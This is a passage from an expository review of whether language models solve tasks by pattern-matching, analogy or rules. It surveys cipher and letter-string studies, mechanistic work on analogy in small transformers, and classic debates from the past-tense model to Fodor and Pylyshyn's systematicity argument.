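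Whether an exemplar system solves the ABA puzzle depends on how it measures distance, so the exemplar account makes no prediction about the puzzle until someone specifies the measure. If the system compares sequences by spelling or topic, "ticket cloud ticket" is no closer to "lamp river lamp" than "ticket cloud cloud" is. If its measure registers whether the last word repeats the first, "ticket cloud ticket" is much closer, and the system would answer "ticket".

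### Heuristics and the pull of the familiar

A heuristic uses some features of the input and ignores the rest. For example, "copy the first word of the line" solves every ABA puzzle, even with unfamiliar words, but fails on every ABB puzzle. A heuristic can therefore work perfectly on new inputs if the features it ignores don't matter. Some researchers suspect that language models do arithmetic using collections of such heuristics.

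One possible shortcut is to favour text that is common anyway. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that next-word training would make models more accurate when the right answer is likely text or the task is common, even if the task has only one correct answer. They tested GPT-4 on ciphers that shift every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. It decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when the answer was an unlikely string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, it was correct 97% of the time for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones.

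How common the task was also mattered. A shift of 13 places is over a hundred times as common online as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded one message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer has the right number of words, and its first four words have the right lengths. The model seems to have used part of the coded message and filled in the rest with plausible English.

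A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning…* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The difference between common and rare tasks almost disappeared on the original tests but returned on harder ones, such as sorting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. These models are old, so their scores can't show how strong the effect is in today's systems.

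Frequency effects do not show that a model lacks the right procedure. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a decoded message is

P(message | code) ∝ P(code | message) × P(message)

When a system decodes perfectly, the code leaves only one possible message, so how likely that message was beforehand makes no difference. But if the system sometimes misreads a letter, several messages remain possible and the familiar one has an advantage. A system that follows the correct rule with occasional errors would therefore favor familiar messages, as would one that guesses from familiar phrases. Ku and colleagues accordingly present the *Embers* results as an analysis of the function that models compute, not of the algorithm they use.

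Better instructions can reduce the gap. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which tests a method for generating prompts, found its largest gains on uncommon shifts. It suggests this is because the prompts guide the model through the step where counting runs past the end of the alphabet. If so, some of the earlier errors were slips in a procedure the models could carry out.

### Patterns with open slots

Some patterns contain no particular content words. The linguist Adele Goldberg argued in 1995 that a language consists largely of "constructions", which range from fixed idioms such as "kick the bucket" to bare templates such as subject-verb-object-object. That template fits both "Lisa bought Mary a book" and a sentence made of invented words.

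Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, tested how much meaning a language model can recover from such templates. They replaced most of the content words in a text with nonsense, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", but kept the word order, the small grammatical words and endings such as "-ing". Then they asked a model to translate the result into normal English. In one passage, "He dragged a second chair" became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", which the model translated as "He dragged a spare chair".

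Some of their examples could involve memory. Models identified the first verse of "Jabberwocky" even when BLANK replaced nearly every content word, but the poem is famous, and the distinctive words and structure that remain may be enough to retrieve it. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas therefore also used a sports article on the day it appeared, which can't have been in the training data for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini correctly inferred that the text was about an American football player with 88 receptions for 884 yards and a one-year deal worth $12 million. It named the wrong teams and changed "seven years of relative mediocrity" to "earlier seasons of steady growth", which is the opposite judgement.

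In these errors, the model recovered what the structure and the surviving numbers could determine, and filled in the rest with something typical of the genre. For example, a Reddit post about whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw became a post about the flavouring MSG. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", OpenAI's o3 produced a nearly correct version about smoked beef.

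The study consists mostly of selected examples, and its full results are not yet available, so it doesn't show how often models succeed. The texts also kept their numbers and always used the same nonsense word for a given original word. Even so, the sports article rules out lookup of the whole text, and counts of exact word sequences would help little when most of the words are new.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas call this ability pattern-matching and regard it as a key ingredient of intelligence in both people and machines. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses related tasks, in which models write in an invented language that differs from English only in, say, its verbs. It presents the results as evidence of "meaning-mediated abstraction". The two papers use different names for what may be the same mechanism.

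Pattern-matching of this kind involves grasping structure, because fitting a sentence to a template means working out which word plays which part. It still differs from applying rules that ignore content. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas contrast a calculator, which adds in the same way whatever the numbers are, with a construction, which can restrict what goes into its slots. English speakers say "jog her memory" or "jog Bill's memory", but not "jog the envelope's memory". This difference disappears if a template's slots accept anything. A model that fits "ticket cloud" to the template X Y X, where X and Y can be any words, will give the same answers as a model that applies the rule "repeat the first item".

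### Does next-token training settle the question?

A training objective does not fully describe the system it produces. A network might become good at predicting the answers to sums by memorising them or by learning to add, and the objective rewards both. Many people nonetheless skip the evidence about particular mechanisms and argue that a model trained to predict the next token can only match patterns. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. It also leaves out the later stages of training, which reward other things, such as following instructions.

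Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) makes a similar argument using Marr's levels. Kelly argues that "pattern matching" describes the task reasonably well, since the task is to predict text, but leaves the algorithm almost entirely open. Kelly compares it to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain the river's course. This shows that the description is incomplete, but experiments on trained networks are needed to determine whether the algorithm is something other than pattern-matching.

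The training objective is still useful evidence about a model's behaviour. McCoy and colleagues used it to make predictions about common and rare answers, and the predictions held. They did not claim that the objective explains everything about a model.

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) defends the opposing view. Højer treats a model's next-token probabilities as a Markov kernel, a function that maps each context to a probability distribution over the next token. Since the context has a maximum length, the next token depends only on a limited stretch of preceding text. Training fits the kernel to the statistics of its data and never requires it to obey logic. When a model gives the same answer to two logically equivalent questions, Højer attributes this to a regularity learned from the data, without an explicit logical mechanism to guarantee it.

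Højer is right that next-token training offers no such guarantee. But a kernel specifies only which outputs follow which inputs, and many algorithms can compute the same kernel. A calculator that adds by carrying and prints its answer one digit at a time is also a Markov kernel, because it gives the correct next digit a probability of 1, and it contains a procedure for addition. Højer acknowledges that a transformer computes its probabilities quite differently from a simple Markov model, and that nobody knows whether language models can in principle enforce logical structure.

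Højer also proposes two measurements that would make the dispute more concrete. One is how far a model's probabilities shift when someone rewords a problem without changing its logic. The other is how far the model falls short of certainty about a conclusion that follows by a given rule. The experimenter has to choose the rewordings for the first and the rule for the second beforehand.

The claim that a model matches patterns needs the same kind of choice. Calling the model a Markov kernel is compatible with any answer to the ABA puzzle. The claim that it uses counts of exact word sequences rules out some answers, and Llama3-70B's results refute that claim. To test Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval", one would have to specify what the model retrieves and which inputs count as similar. Someone who claims that the model uses templates would have to state which words can fill the slots, so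 that an experimenter could try words that should not fit.

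## Analogy: applying the relations of one case to another

Two cases are analogous when their parts are related in the same way, even if the parts have little in common. A model must already have learned a template such as X Y X to use it, but it can draw an analogy using a relation it finds in the example at hand. On the analogical account of the ABA puzzle, the model matched "ticket" with "lamp" and "cloud" with "river". Since "lamp" returns at the end of its line, "ticket" should return too.

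### Structure-mapping

The standard definition comes from the psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory (1983). Gentner separated attributes, which describe one object, from relations, which connect two or more. An analogy pairs the objects of a familiar case, the base, with those of a new case, the target. It then carries relations across and leaves attributes behind. If the pairing M sends object a to M(a) and object b to M(b), then

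R(a, b) in the base suggests R(M(a), M(b)) in the target.

In Gentner's best-known example, the base is the solar system and the target is the atom, as physicists pictured it in the early twentieth century. The mapping M pairs the sun with the nucleus and a planet with an electron.

| Solar system | Kind of statement | Atom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sun is yellow | Attribute | Left behind |
| The sun is hotter than the planet | Isolated relation | Left behind |
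| The sun attracts the planet | Relation | The nucleus attracts the electron |
| The planet revolves around the sun | Relation | The electron revolves around the nucleus |
| The attraction causes the revolving | Relation between relations | The attraction causes the revolving |

The difference in temperature is a relation, but it does not help explain the orbits. Gentner argued that people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system, especially a causal one, and called this preference systematicity.

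A light bulb shares more features with the sun than a nucleus does, since it is hot and bright, but it doesn't help explain orbits. A physicist applying a rule, such as the law of electrical attraction, can calculate the force on an electron without thinking about planets. An analogy, by contrast, needs the base case, and it only suggests a conclusion, which may be wrong. Electrons, for example, turned out not to follow planetary orbits. But someone who has met several cases with the same relations may remember only the relations and later apply them as a rule.

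### Letter strings with several good answers

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter strings as a simple domain for studying analogy. A typical problem is "If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?"

| Description of the change from abc to abd | Answer for ijk |
| --- | --- |
| Replace the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet | ijl |
| Replace the last letter with d | ijd |
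| Replace every c with d | ijk |
| Write abd, whatever the string | abd |

All four descriptions fit the example exactly. Only the first uses a relation, the one between a letter and its successor, to describe the change, which is why ijl looks like the best analogy. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) note in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that such problems have no single correct answer, although people generally agree on one.

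Solvers are less likely to agree in other cases. Suppose adcbe becomes abcde. The change could be sorting the letters or swapping the second with the fourth. Given mjkli, a solver who sorts will answer ijklm, and a solver who swaps will answer mlkji. Both have found a relation in the example and applied it to the new string. The experiments below nonetheless count only one answer as correct, so a model can score low either because it found no relation or because it found a different one from the experimenter's.

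### GPT-3 against undergraduates

The dispute over whether language models can reason by analogy developed around models that are now several generations old. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Its letter-string problems used six kinds of change, such as extending a sequence, removing a repeated letter and sorting. In the harder problems, the target also differed in kind from the base, for example by running backwards, doubling every letter or using numbers.

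GPT-3 did better on average than the 57 students. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times theirs, so on problems that students got right half the time, it would get about 64% right. It also tended to do worse on the same types of problem as the students did (a correlation of 0.7 across types). It still did well when the target was not a string of letters, as in "abc becomes abd, so cold cool warm becomes what?", although it did worse with some changes than with others.

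In a smaller test, Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a tumour with rays. A single ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The intended solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. GPT-3 instead proposed injecting a radiation source. After reading a story about a general who splits an army into small groups and sends them to a fortress along separate roads, it found the intended solution and could match the parts of the story to the parts of the puzzle. When the researchers added two irrelevant stories, it proposed the injection again until they prompted it to consider the earlier stories. People show the same pattern. The puzzle is famous enough that the general's story may have helped GPT-3 recall a published solution, so this test is weaker evidence than the letter strings.

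GPT-3 did worst when it had to match stories by their relations alone, which is central to analogy in structure-mapping theory. Each problem in this test had a base story and two candidate stories, only one of which had the same causal structure as the base. When the candidates had different characters and settings from the base, GPT-3's choices were not reliably better than chance, while the students' choices were.

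### Scrambled alphabets

Webpages discuss letter-string problems, so GPT-3's training data could have included similar ones. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore tested it with a made-up alphabet beginning x y l k w b f z t n j r and included changes that skip a letter. For example, if xylk becomes xylb, the matching answer for tnjr is tnja. GPT-3 got fewer than one in ten right on most of the six kinds of change. It did as well as people only on sorting and on removing a repeated letter, which can be done by rearranging or deleting letters already in the string. The 121 students who took the same test did about as well as with the ordinary alphabet.

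Lewis and Mitchell varied the alphabet more systematically, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place or replacing the letters with other symbols. They tested three GPT models and 263 people. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, with roughly the same accuracy on each. GPT-4 averaged 45%, and its accuracy fell as the alphabets became less familiar. People's advantage shrank on harder problems. With three extra differences between base and target, people scored 26% and GPT-4 scored 20%.

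The models understood the new alphabets to some extent. When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 which letter came next in a given alphabet, it always answered correctly. It could therefore use the relation the analogies required, at least when that was all the question asked for.

Their results on grids of digits were mixed. Each grid had three rows of three cells, and the solver had to work out what belonged in the one blank cell. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy (81% before, 79% after), as one would expect of a solver that tracks relations and ignores what fills the cells. But moving the blank from the bottom right corner to a random cell cut its accuracy to 48%, even though it could say where the blank was. People scored 77% with the blank moved, slightly more than before. GPT-4 may have done better with the blank in the last cell because the puzzle then becomes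 a text to continue, which is what next-token training rewards.

On the story problems, GPT-4 chose correctly 18 times out of 18 when the right story came first and 13 times out of 18 when it came second. People chose correctly 78% of the time in either order. GPT-4 was not comparing causal structure alone, since the order of the stories affected its choices.

### Was it counting?

In their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued that the models failed because they count badly, and solving a problem in a scrambled alphabet requires converting letters into positions in a list. They let GPT-4 write and run code and tested it on 120 problems. In one, qahv becomes qahm, and the model had to change kwbf in the same way. It used code to look up the positions and found that 12, 13, 14, 15 had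 become 12, 13, 14, 17. It then moved the last letter of kwbf two places along the scrambled alphabet and correctly answered kwbt.

With code, GPT-4 did about as well as people, but it still got 50 of the 120 problems wrong, including all 20 that required repairing a faulty sequence. Webb and colleagues found that 23 of the 50 errors followed a valid alternative rule, such as swapping instead of sorting. If those count as analogies, GPT-4 gave defensible answers to 93 of the 120 problems.

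Lewis and Mitchell rejected the explanation. They argued that finding the letter after b or p doesn't require knowing that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first, and that Hofstadter had designed letter strings so that arithmetic would play no part. Their objection is strongest for one-step changes, where GPT-4 could already name the next letter. It is weaker for problems that skip a letter, since these involve at least some counting.

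The reply also changed two things at once, because GPT-4 could write out its reasoning when it had code but could give only its answer when it didn't. Writing out the reasoning may have helped by itself. The counting explanation does have some support from ten problems in which the sequence grew by skipping a letter. GPT-4 used code to check the size of the skip on only one of them. It got that problem right but got the other nine wrong because it used a step of one. Counting was therefore an obstacle on some problems, but it can't explain the difficulty with repairing sequences.

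### The same test in 2026

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave the scrambled-alphabet test to five recent models. Each model answered 1,200 problems.

| Model | Accuracy, steps of one | Accuracy, steps of two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
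| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues scored 51.5% on steps of two, and four of the five models now score higher. The best models can solve problems with a scrambled alphabet, so the earlier failures don't show that language models in general can't solve them.

Models still do worst on problems that require repairing a faulty sequence. When the sequence moved in steps of two, Kimi-K3 got 48% of these problems right, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%. Long and colleagues accepted only the expected answer. In 2024, 16 of GPT-4's 20 errors on this kind of problem followed a valid alternative rule, so some of the newer models' errors may also be analogies based on a different rule from the expected one.

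The high scores also call for caution because the test uses a single scrambled alphabet, and its problems have been available for download since 2024, so the models may have trained on them. GPT-5.4's score on steps of one also rose with reasoning effort, from 89% at the lowest setting to 99% at the highest. A model that reasons at length could convert letters to positions and do arithmetic on them, as GPT-4 did with code. That procedure finds a relation in one string and applies it to another, as an analogy requires, but its steps are ordinary rules. The scores cannot show whether GPT-5.4 works this way.

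### A network that maps one set onto another

Researchers can watch an analogy form in a network small enough to study in full. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained transformers on two made-up sets of entities, ten in each by default. Within the first set, a label marks the relation from each entity to each of the others. The second set has different entities but copies the labels. If the sets were the solar system and the atom, the training data would contain three kinds of statement:

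1. Single facts, such as "sun r17 planet" and "nucleus r17 electron".
2. Composed facts, such as "sun r17 r40 moon", which follows from "sun r17 planet" and "planet r40 moon".
3. Correspondences, such as "sun f nucleus", where f is a special token that asks for the counterpart in the other set.

The network's inputs are arbitrary tokens, so it can't use any knowledge about suns. The researchers held back a tenth of the composed facts and a tenth of the correspondences for testing. At the default size, that was only one correspondence, although they also trained networks on larger sets. To name a counterpart when the correspondence was absent from its training data, a network has to identify which entity in the second set has the matching relations.

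The default network had one layer and one attention head. It first learned the training facts, then learned to compose facts it had not seen combined, and only later found the missing counterparts.

*Alignment.* Minegishi and colleagues looked at the vectors that the network had learned for the entities. They measured how close counterparts lay with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

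Here hᵢ is the vector for entity i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are counterparts and 0 otherwise, so the energy is a sum of squared distances between counterparts. For example, suppose the vectors are two-dimensional, with the sun at (0, 0), the planet at (0, 2), the nucleus at (3, 2) and the electron at (3, 0). The sun and nucleus are √13 apart, as are the planet and electron, so the energy is 13 + 13 = 26, counting each pair once. If the nucleus and electron swap places, each pair is 3 apart and the energy falls to 18.

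In the second arrangement, the step from the sun to the nucleus is also the same as the step from the planet to the electron; both are (3, 0). Low energy does not guarantee that these steps match, because energy also falls if all the vectors shrink while their arrangement stays the same. Minegishi and colleagues therefore checked the direction of the steps separately.

*Addition.* Once the sets line up, one vector can take any entity to its counterpart:

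vector for the counterpart ≈ vector for the entity + vector for f

The attention head copies information about the entity to the position of f, and the network adds it to the vector already there. During training, energy fell first and attention from f to the entity grew. As the network got better at finding counterparts, the step from one counterpart to the other came to point in the same direction as the vector for f. Researchers had long known of similar arithmetic with word vectors, where the step from "man" to "woman" is close to the step from "king" to "queen".

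This ability depended heavily on the training conditions. With 100 relation labels instead of the default 10,000, it never appeared. With 1,000 labels, it sometimes appeared and then faded as training went on, while the energy rose again. It also failed when the researchers removed too many single facts, although composition still worked. It declined steadily as they replaced more of the copied labels in the second set with random ones.

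Weight decay, a training setting that keeps shrinking the weights, helped in small amounts. At the strongest setting, the networks could still compose facts but could not find counterparts. Composition improved steadily with network size, but finding counterparts did not reliably improve. Networks with vectors of length 64 almost never succeeded, those with lengths of 128 and 256 succeeded more often, and a length of 512 made the task harder again. Adding layers also hurt, but deeper networks recovered with a different learning rate, so Minegishi and colleagues warn that the effect of depth may come from how they trained the networks rather than depth itself.

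### Matching signs in pretrained models

Minegishi and colleagues then gave a similar problem to Google's Gemma 2 models in a prompt. The prompt stated two relations within each of two small sets and one correspondence between the sets, and asked for another correspondence. The smaller model, with two billion weights, gave the right answer a probability of 74%. The energy between counterparts began to fall in the later layers, and the probability of the right answer rose as the energy fell. Llama models showed the same pattern, as did the larger Gemma model on 868 analogy questions in ordinary language.

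This evidence is correlational. The researchers did not patch the aligned vectors into another run to see whether the answer changed, and they leave this test for future work. The evidence from the pretrained models mostly concerns alignment, so it does not show whether those models find the answer by adding a vector.

Gemma's success also depended on notation. When the researchers removed the brackets and letters that marked the entities and left only numbers, the probability of the right answer fell from 74% to 9%, even though the relations were the same. The researchers suggest that the markers help the model keep track of the entities.

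### Shared features and the order of training

*Feature Resemblance*, by Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), gives a mathematical account of how training could produce such transfer. In an analogical argument, as the paper defines it, two things share some properties and one has a further property, so the other probably has it too. For example, a chair and a sofa are both for resting, and a sofa is furniture, so a chair is probably furniture.

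Suppose a network first learns that chairs and sofas are both for resting. Because it must give the same output for both, training pushes their internal vectors together. When the network later learns to answer "furniture" for a sofa, it also gives that answer for a chair because the two vectors are nearly identical. Xu and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified transformer, whether the network learns the facts in this order or all together.

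The inference fails when the order is reversed. If the network learns that a chair is for resting and a sofa is furniture, and then that a sofa is for resting, it can fit the last fact without making the vectors for chair and sofa similar. The proof partly assumes this result, because it holds the vectors fixed during the second phase. But the order also mattered in a GPT-2 network in which every weight could change. The network drew the conclusion in 100% of cases when it learned the shared property first, and in under 1% when it learned it last.

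The researchers also trained existing language models further on everyday facts of this kind.

| Model | All facts together | Category learned last | Shared use learned last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

The order has a weaker effect here than in the theory, but the effect is in the same direction in all three models. The link to the internal vectors is less clear in the largest model. The three conditions looked much alike across its full vectors, and the expected difference appeared only when Xu and colleagues limited the comparison to the most active fifth of the units in part of the network.

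By Gentner's definition, the chair and the sofa are a case of similarity, because they share an attribute rather than a relation. Xu and colleagues reply that their definition also covers relational analogies if a pair of objects is treated as a single thing with its own properties. That works in principle, but a network would first have to represent the pair and its relation, and their experiments don't test whether it does. Their work most directly explains how an exemplar-like system could arise inside a transformer, with training determining which things count as similar.

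### Comparing what a model encodes with what it answers

A model might represent an analogy internally and still fail to use it when asked. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) looked for such a gap with two tasks. One was to find stories that illustrate the same proverb, whatever their characters and setting, and the other was to find phrases with parallel wording in Augustine's Latin sermons. They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3 models and also asked models directly to score the candidates. They measured performance by mean average precision, which is 1 when every true match ranks above every other candidate.

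| Task | Llama, by probe | Llama, by prompt | GPT-5.2, by prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories with the same proverb | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Parallel phrases in sermons | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

McGovern and colleagues take the large gap between probing and prompting on the sermons as a sign that Llama encodes the parallels but can't use them when prompted, but the probe may simply have identified phrases that were close together. Parallel phrases usually are, and in the study's control experiment, a method that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98, more than the probe. The prompts presented the candidates in random order to remove this clue, whereas the probes used activations from the full sermon, which can carry information about position.

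The probe did no better than the prompt on the stories, which are closer to analogy in Gentner's sense. It barely beat a plain comparison of the stories' vectors, which scored 0.32. So these results give no evidence that Llama represents deep parallels between stories but fails to report them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on the stories, but nobody outside the companies can probe their activations.

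### Is adding a vector analogy, similarity or a rule?

The operation in the small transformers has features of rules, analogy and pattern-matching. Like a rule, it adds the same vector for f whatever the starting entity. This gives the right answer only if the entity's vector is in the right place, and training placed that vector according to the entity's relations, as an analogy requires. The network then selects the entity whose output vector best fits the result, which is a comparison by similarity, as in pattern-matching.

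Placing the vectors is the step that most deserves to be called analogy, but similarity might explain it too. Ten entities form only 90 ordered pairs, and the default task has 10,000 possible labels, so most labels never occur and almost all of those that do appear only once in each set. If r17 follows only "sun" in the first set and only "nucleus" in the second, a network could treat "comes before r17" as a feature that the two entities share. It could then align them the same way it aligns the chair and the sofa, without keeping track of what the sun is related to.

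A network that matches entities only by the labels of their relations should confuse two entities that have the same labels but different partners. For example, each set might contain two entities that both have the relations "attracts" and "lights", and differ only in which entity they attract and which they light. A mapping that preserves whole relations can tell these two apart. An experimenter could build many such pairs into the training data and test whether the network still finds the right counterparts.

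A general rule should also work when the notation changes, so Gemma's failure without brackets counts against the idea that it applies such a rule to any symbols. The failure doesn't count against analogy in the same way, because a model can only map relations that it can read from the prompt.

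## Rules: operations that apply to anything that fills a variable

A rule, unlike an analogy, needs no base case. It is an operation defined over variables, and it applies in the same way whatever fills them. In the ABA puzzle, the rule is

X, Y → X

where X is the first word of the line and Y the second. To apply it to "ticket cloud", a solver needs to know only which word came first.

The positions in a structure are its roles, and the items that occupy them are its fillers. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the role of subject and "dogs" the role of object. Roles and fillers are independent if each filler has the same representation in every role and if an operation on a role works for any filler. A network with unrelated codes for "cats as subject" and "cats as object" lacks this independence, so what it learns about cats as the subject doesn't help it when cats are the object.

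For rules that only copy or move items, there is an exact way to say that the filler makes no difference. Let π be a renaming that consistently swaps words for other words. Then the function f must satisfy

f(π(X), π(Y)) = π(f(X, Y))

In other words, renaming the words and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then renaming. "Repeat the first word" passes this test, but "repeat whichever word comes first in the alphabet" fails it. The second rule gives "cloud" for "ticket cloud", but renaming "ticket" to "apple" changes the output to "apple", even though "cloud" was not renamed. However, the equation describes only outputs, so a table with the right entry for every pair of words would also pass.

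### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that a rule guides. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it correctly. A falling stone fits the rule that distance grows with the square of time, although the stone contains no formula. A rule guides behaviour if the rule helps cause the behaviour, as when a child recites "i before e except after c" and then writes "receive".

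Quine also required that the person be able to state the rule. Linguists who followed Chomsky disagreed, because speakers seem to apply rules of grammar that they can't state. For neural networks, it helps to separate three things that people often run together:

- A system conforms to a rule if its outputs agree with the rule.
- It states a rule if it produces a description of it.
- It computes with a rule if its internal steps link the input to variables and perform the same operation on them whatever the input is.

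A pocket calculator computes with rules for addition but can't state them. A pupil may recite the rule for carrying but add by counting on their fingers. A table of sums conforms to addition for the sums it contains, without stating a rule or computing with one. A chatbot can recite any rule that its training text explains, so reciting a rule is weak evidence that it computes with that rule.

*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) discusses an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans that shows how hard it is to tell whether a speaker computes with a rule or only conforms to it. Suppose a language has ten names and ten predicates, which form 100 sentences. One speaker knows what the 20 words mean and how to combine them. Another has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. Both understand the same sentences. Quine doubted that evidence could decide between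 such accounts of a speaker, but Evans proposed testing them by adding a new name. After each speaker learns one sentence containing the new name, only the first should understand the name with the other nine predicates.

### Past tenses and infants

Psychologists first argued about rules in networks over the English past tense. Most verbs form it by adding "-ed", but some of the most common don't. Children often say "went" at first, later say "goed" as well, and eventually settle on "went". The usual explanation for "goed" was that children had learned the "-ed" rule and were applying it too widely.

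In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland reproduced this sequence in a network that had no explicit rule. A single layer of adjustable connections linked the sound features of a verb to those of its past tense. They trained the network on ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. It learned the common irregular forms, began to make errors like "goed", and then recovered. It also formed the correct past tense of many verbs it had not been trained on.

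Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the errors came from the sudden increase in regular verbs, and that children hear no such increase. The network also made errors unlike a child's, such as "membled" for "mailed". A rule that leaves the stem unchanged and adds "-ed" can't produce "membled". The network's only input was a verb's sound, so it couldn't give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses. These faults were found in one small network, so they don't show that every network would have them, and the network's success doesn't show that children lack a rule.

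In a 1999 study, Gary Marcus and colleagues tested whether seven-month-old infants, who are too young to speak, could learn rules. For two minutes, some infants heard three-syllable ABA sequences such as "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB sequences such as "ga ti ti". Then the infants heard both patterns in new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". In the first experiment, 15 of the 16 infants attended longer to the pattern they had not heard before.

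Because the test used new syllables, counts of which syllable follows which can't explain the result. The infants could have learned from the first part that "ti" often follows "ga", but not which syllables follow "wo" or "fe". A further experiment compared AAB with ABB, to check that the infants weren't just noticing whether a sequence contained a doubled syllable.

This result doesn't show that a rule is necessary. As with the ABA puzzle, comparison with remembered sequences would also work if the measure of similarity took repetition into account. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman responded with a network that first learned to report whether each syllable matched the one before, and then told the two patterns apart in new syllables. Marcus objected that the training signal already contained the relation the network was supposed to discover. The disagreement was now about where the ability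 to detect sameness comes from.

### The argument from systematicity

The most influential case against networks as theories of the mind is an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
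2. Structured symbols explain this. The two thoughts contain the same parts in different positions, and mental processes respond to those positions.
3. A network either lacks structured symbols or merely implements a system that has them.
4. So networks either fail to explain thought or add nothing to the symbolic explanation of it.

To support the first premise, they compared knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone could learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this, and animals, they expected, don't either. They doubted that anyone would find an animal that could learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, but not the one where the triangle is larger than the square.

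The second and third premises rest on a contrast between two ways of inferring "A" from "A and B". A symbolic machine detaches the first part of the expression, which works for any A and B. In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, activity in a unit for "A and B" excites the unit for "A" because training has strengthened the link between them. That link doesn't help the network infer "C" from "C and D". They raised the same objection to a proposal to use single features such as "John-agent" and "John-patient". If each feature is a simple unit, "John-agent" is no more closely related to "John-patient" than to "has-a-handle".

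### Replies to each premise

Critics of the first premise say that people are less systematic than it claims. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested this by teaching 25 people a small invented language. The people interpreted new combinations of its words correctly in 80.7% of cases. In about a quarter of their errors, they translated each word into one symbol, even words that should have worked as functions. People therefore don't follow rules perfectly, but their accuracy was far above chance, so their systematicity still needs an explanation.

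The second premise overstates what symbols guarantee. Robert Hadley pointed out in 1997 that a programmer could build an unsystematic symbol system, such as a program that accepts "John" as a subject but not as an object. Structured symbols make systematic thought possible, but explaining why it is normal requires further assumptions about which symbols and operations a mind has. Practice could also be part of the explanation.

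Several replies attack the third premise. Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that researchers had already built networks with structured representations. David Chalmers argued in 1993 that the argument relies on features that all networks share, including those that implement symbol systems, so it would show that those networks can't be systematic either.

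Paul Smolensky replied by showing how a vector can hold a structure. Adding word vectors together loses the order of the words. If "cats" is (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1), their sum is (4, 3) whichever chases the other. Smolensky's tensor product representation gives each role a vector too, multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, and adds up the resulting grids. Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1), and leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences:

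| Sentence | First row | Second row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cats chase dogs | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Dogs chase cats | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

The two sentences now have different codes. Multiplying the grid by the subject's role vector gives the subject, which here is the first column. That column is (1, 2), or "cats", in the first sentence and (3, 1), or "dogs", in the second. The same operation would recover any other filler of that role. Other role vectors can spread each filler across the whole grid, but the fillers can still be recovered exactly, provided no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

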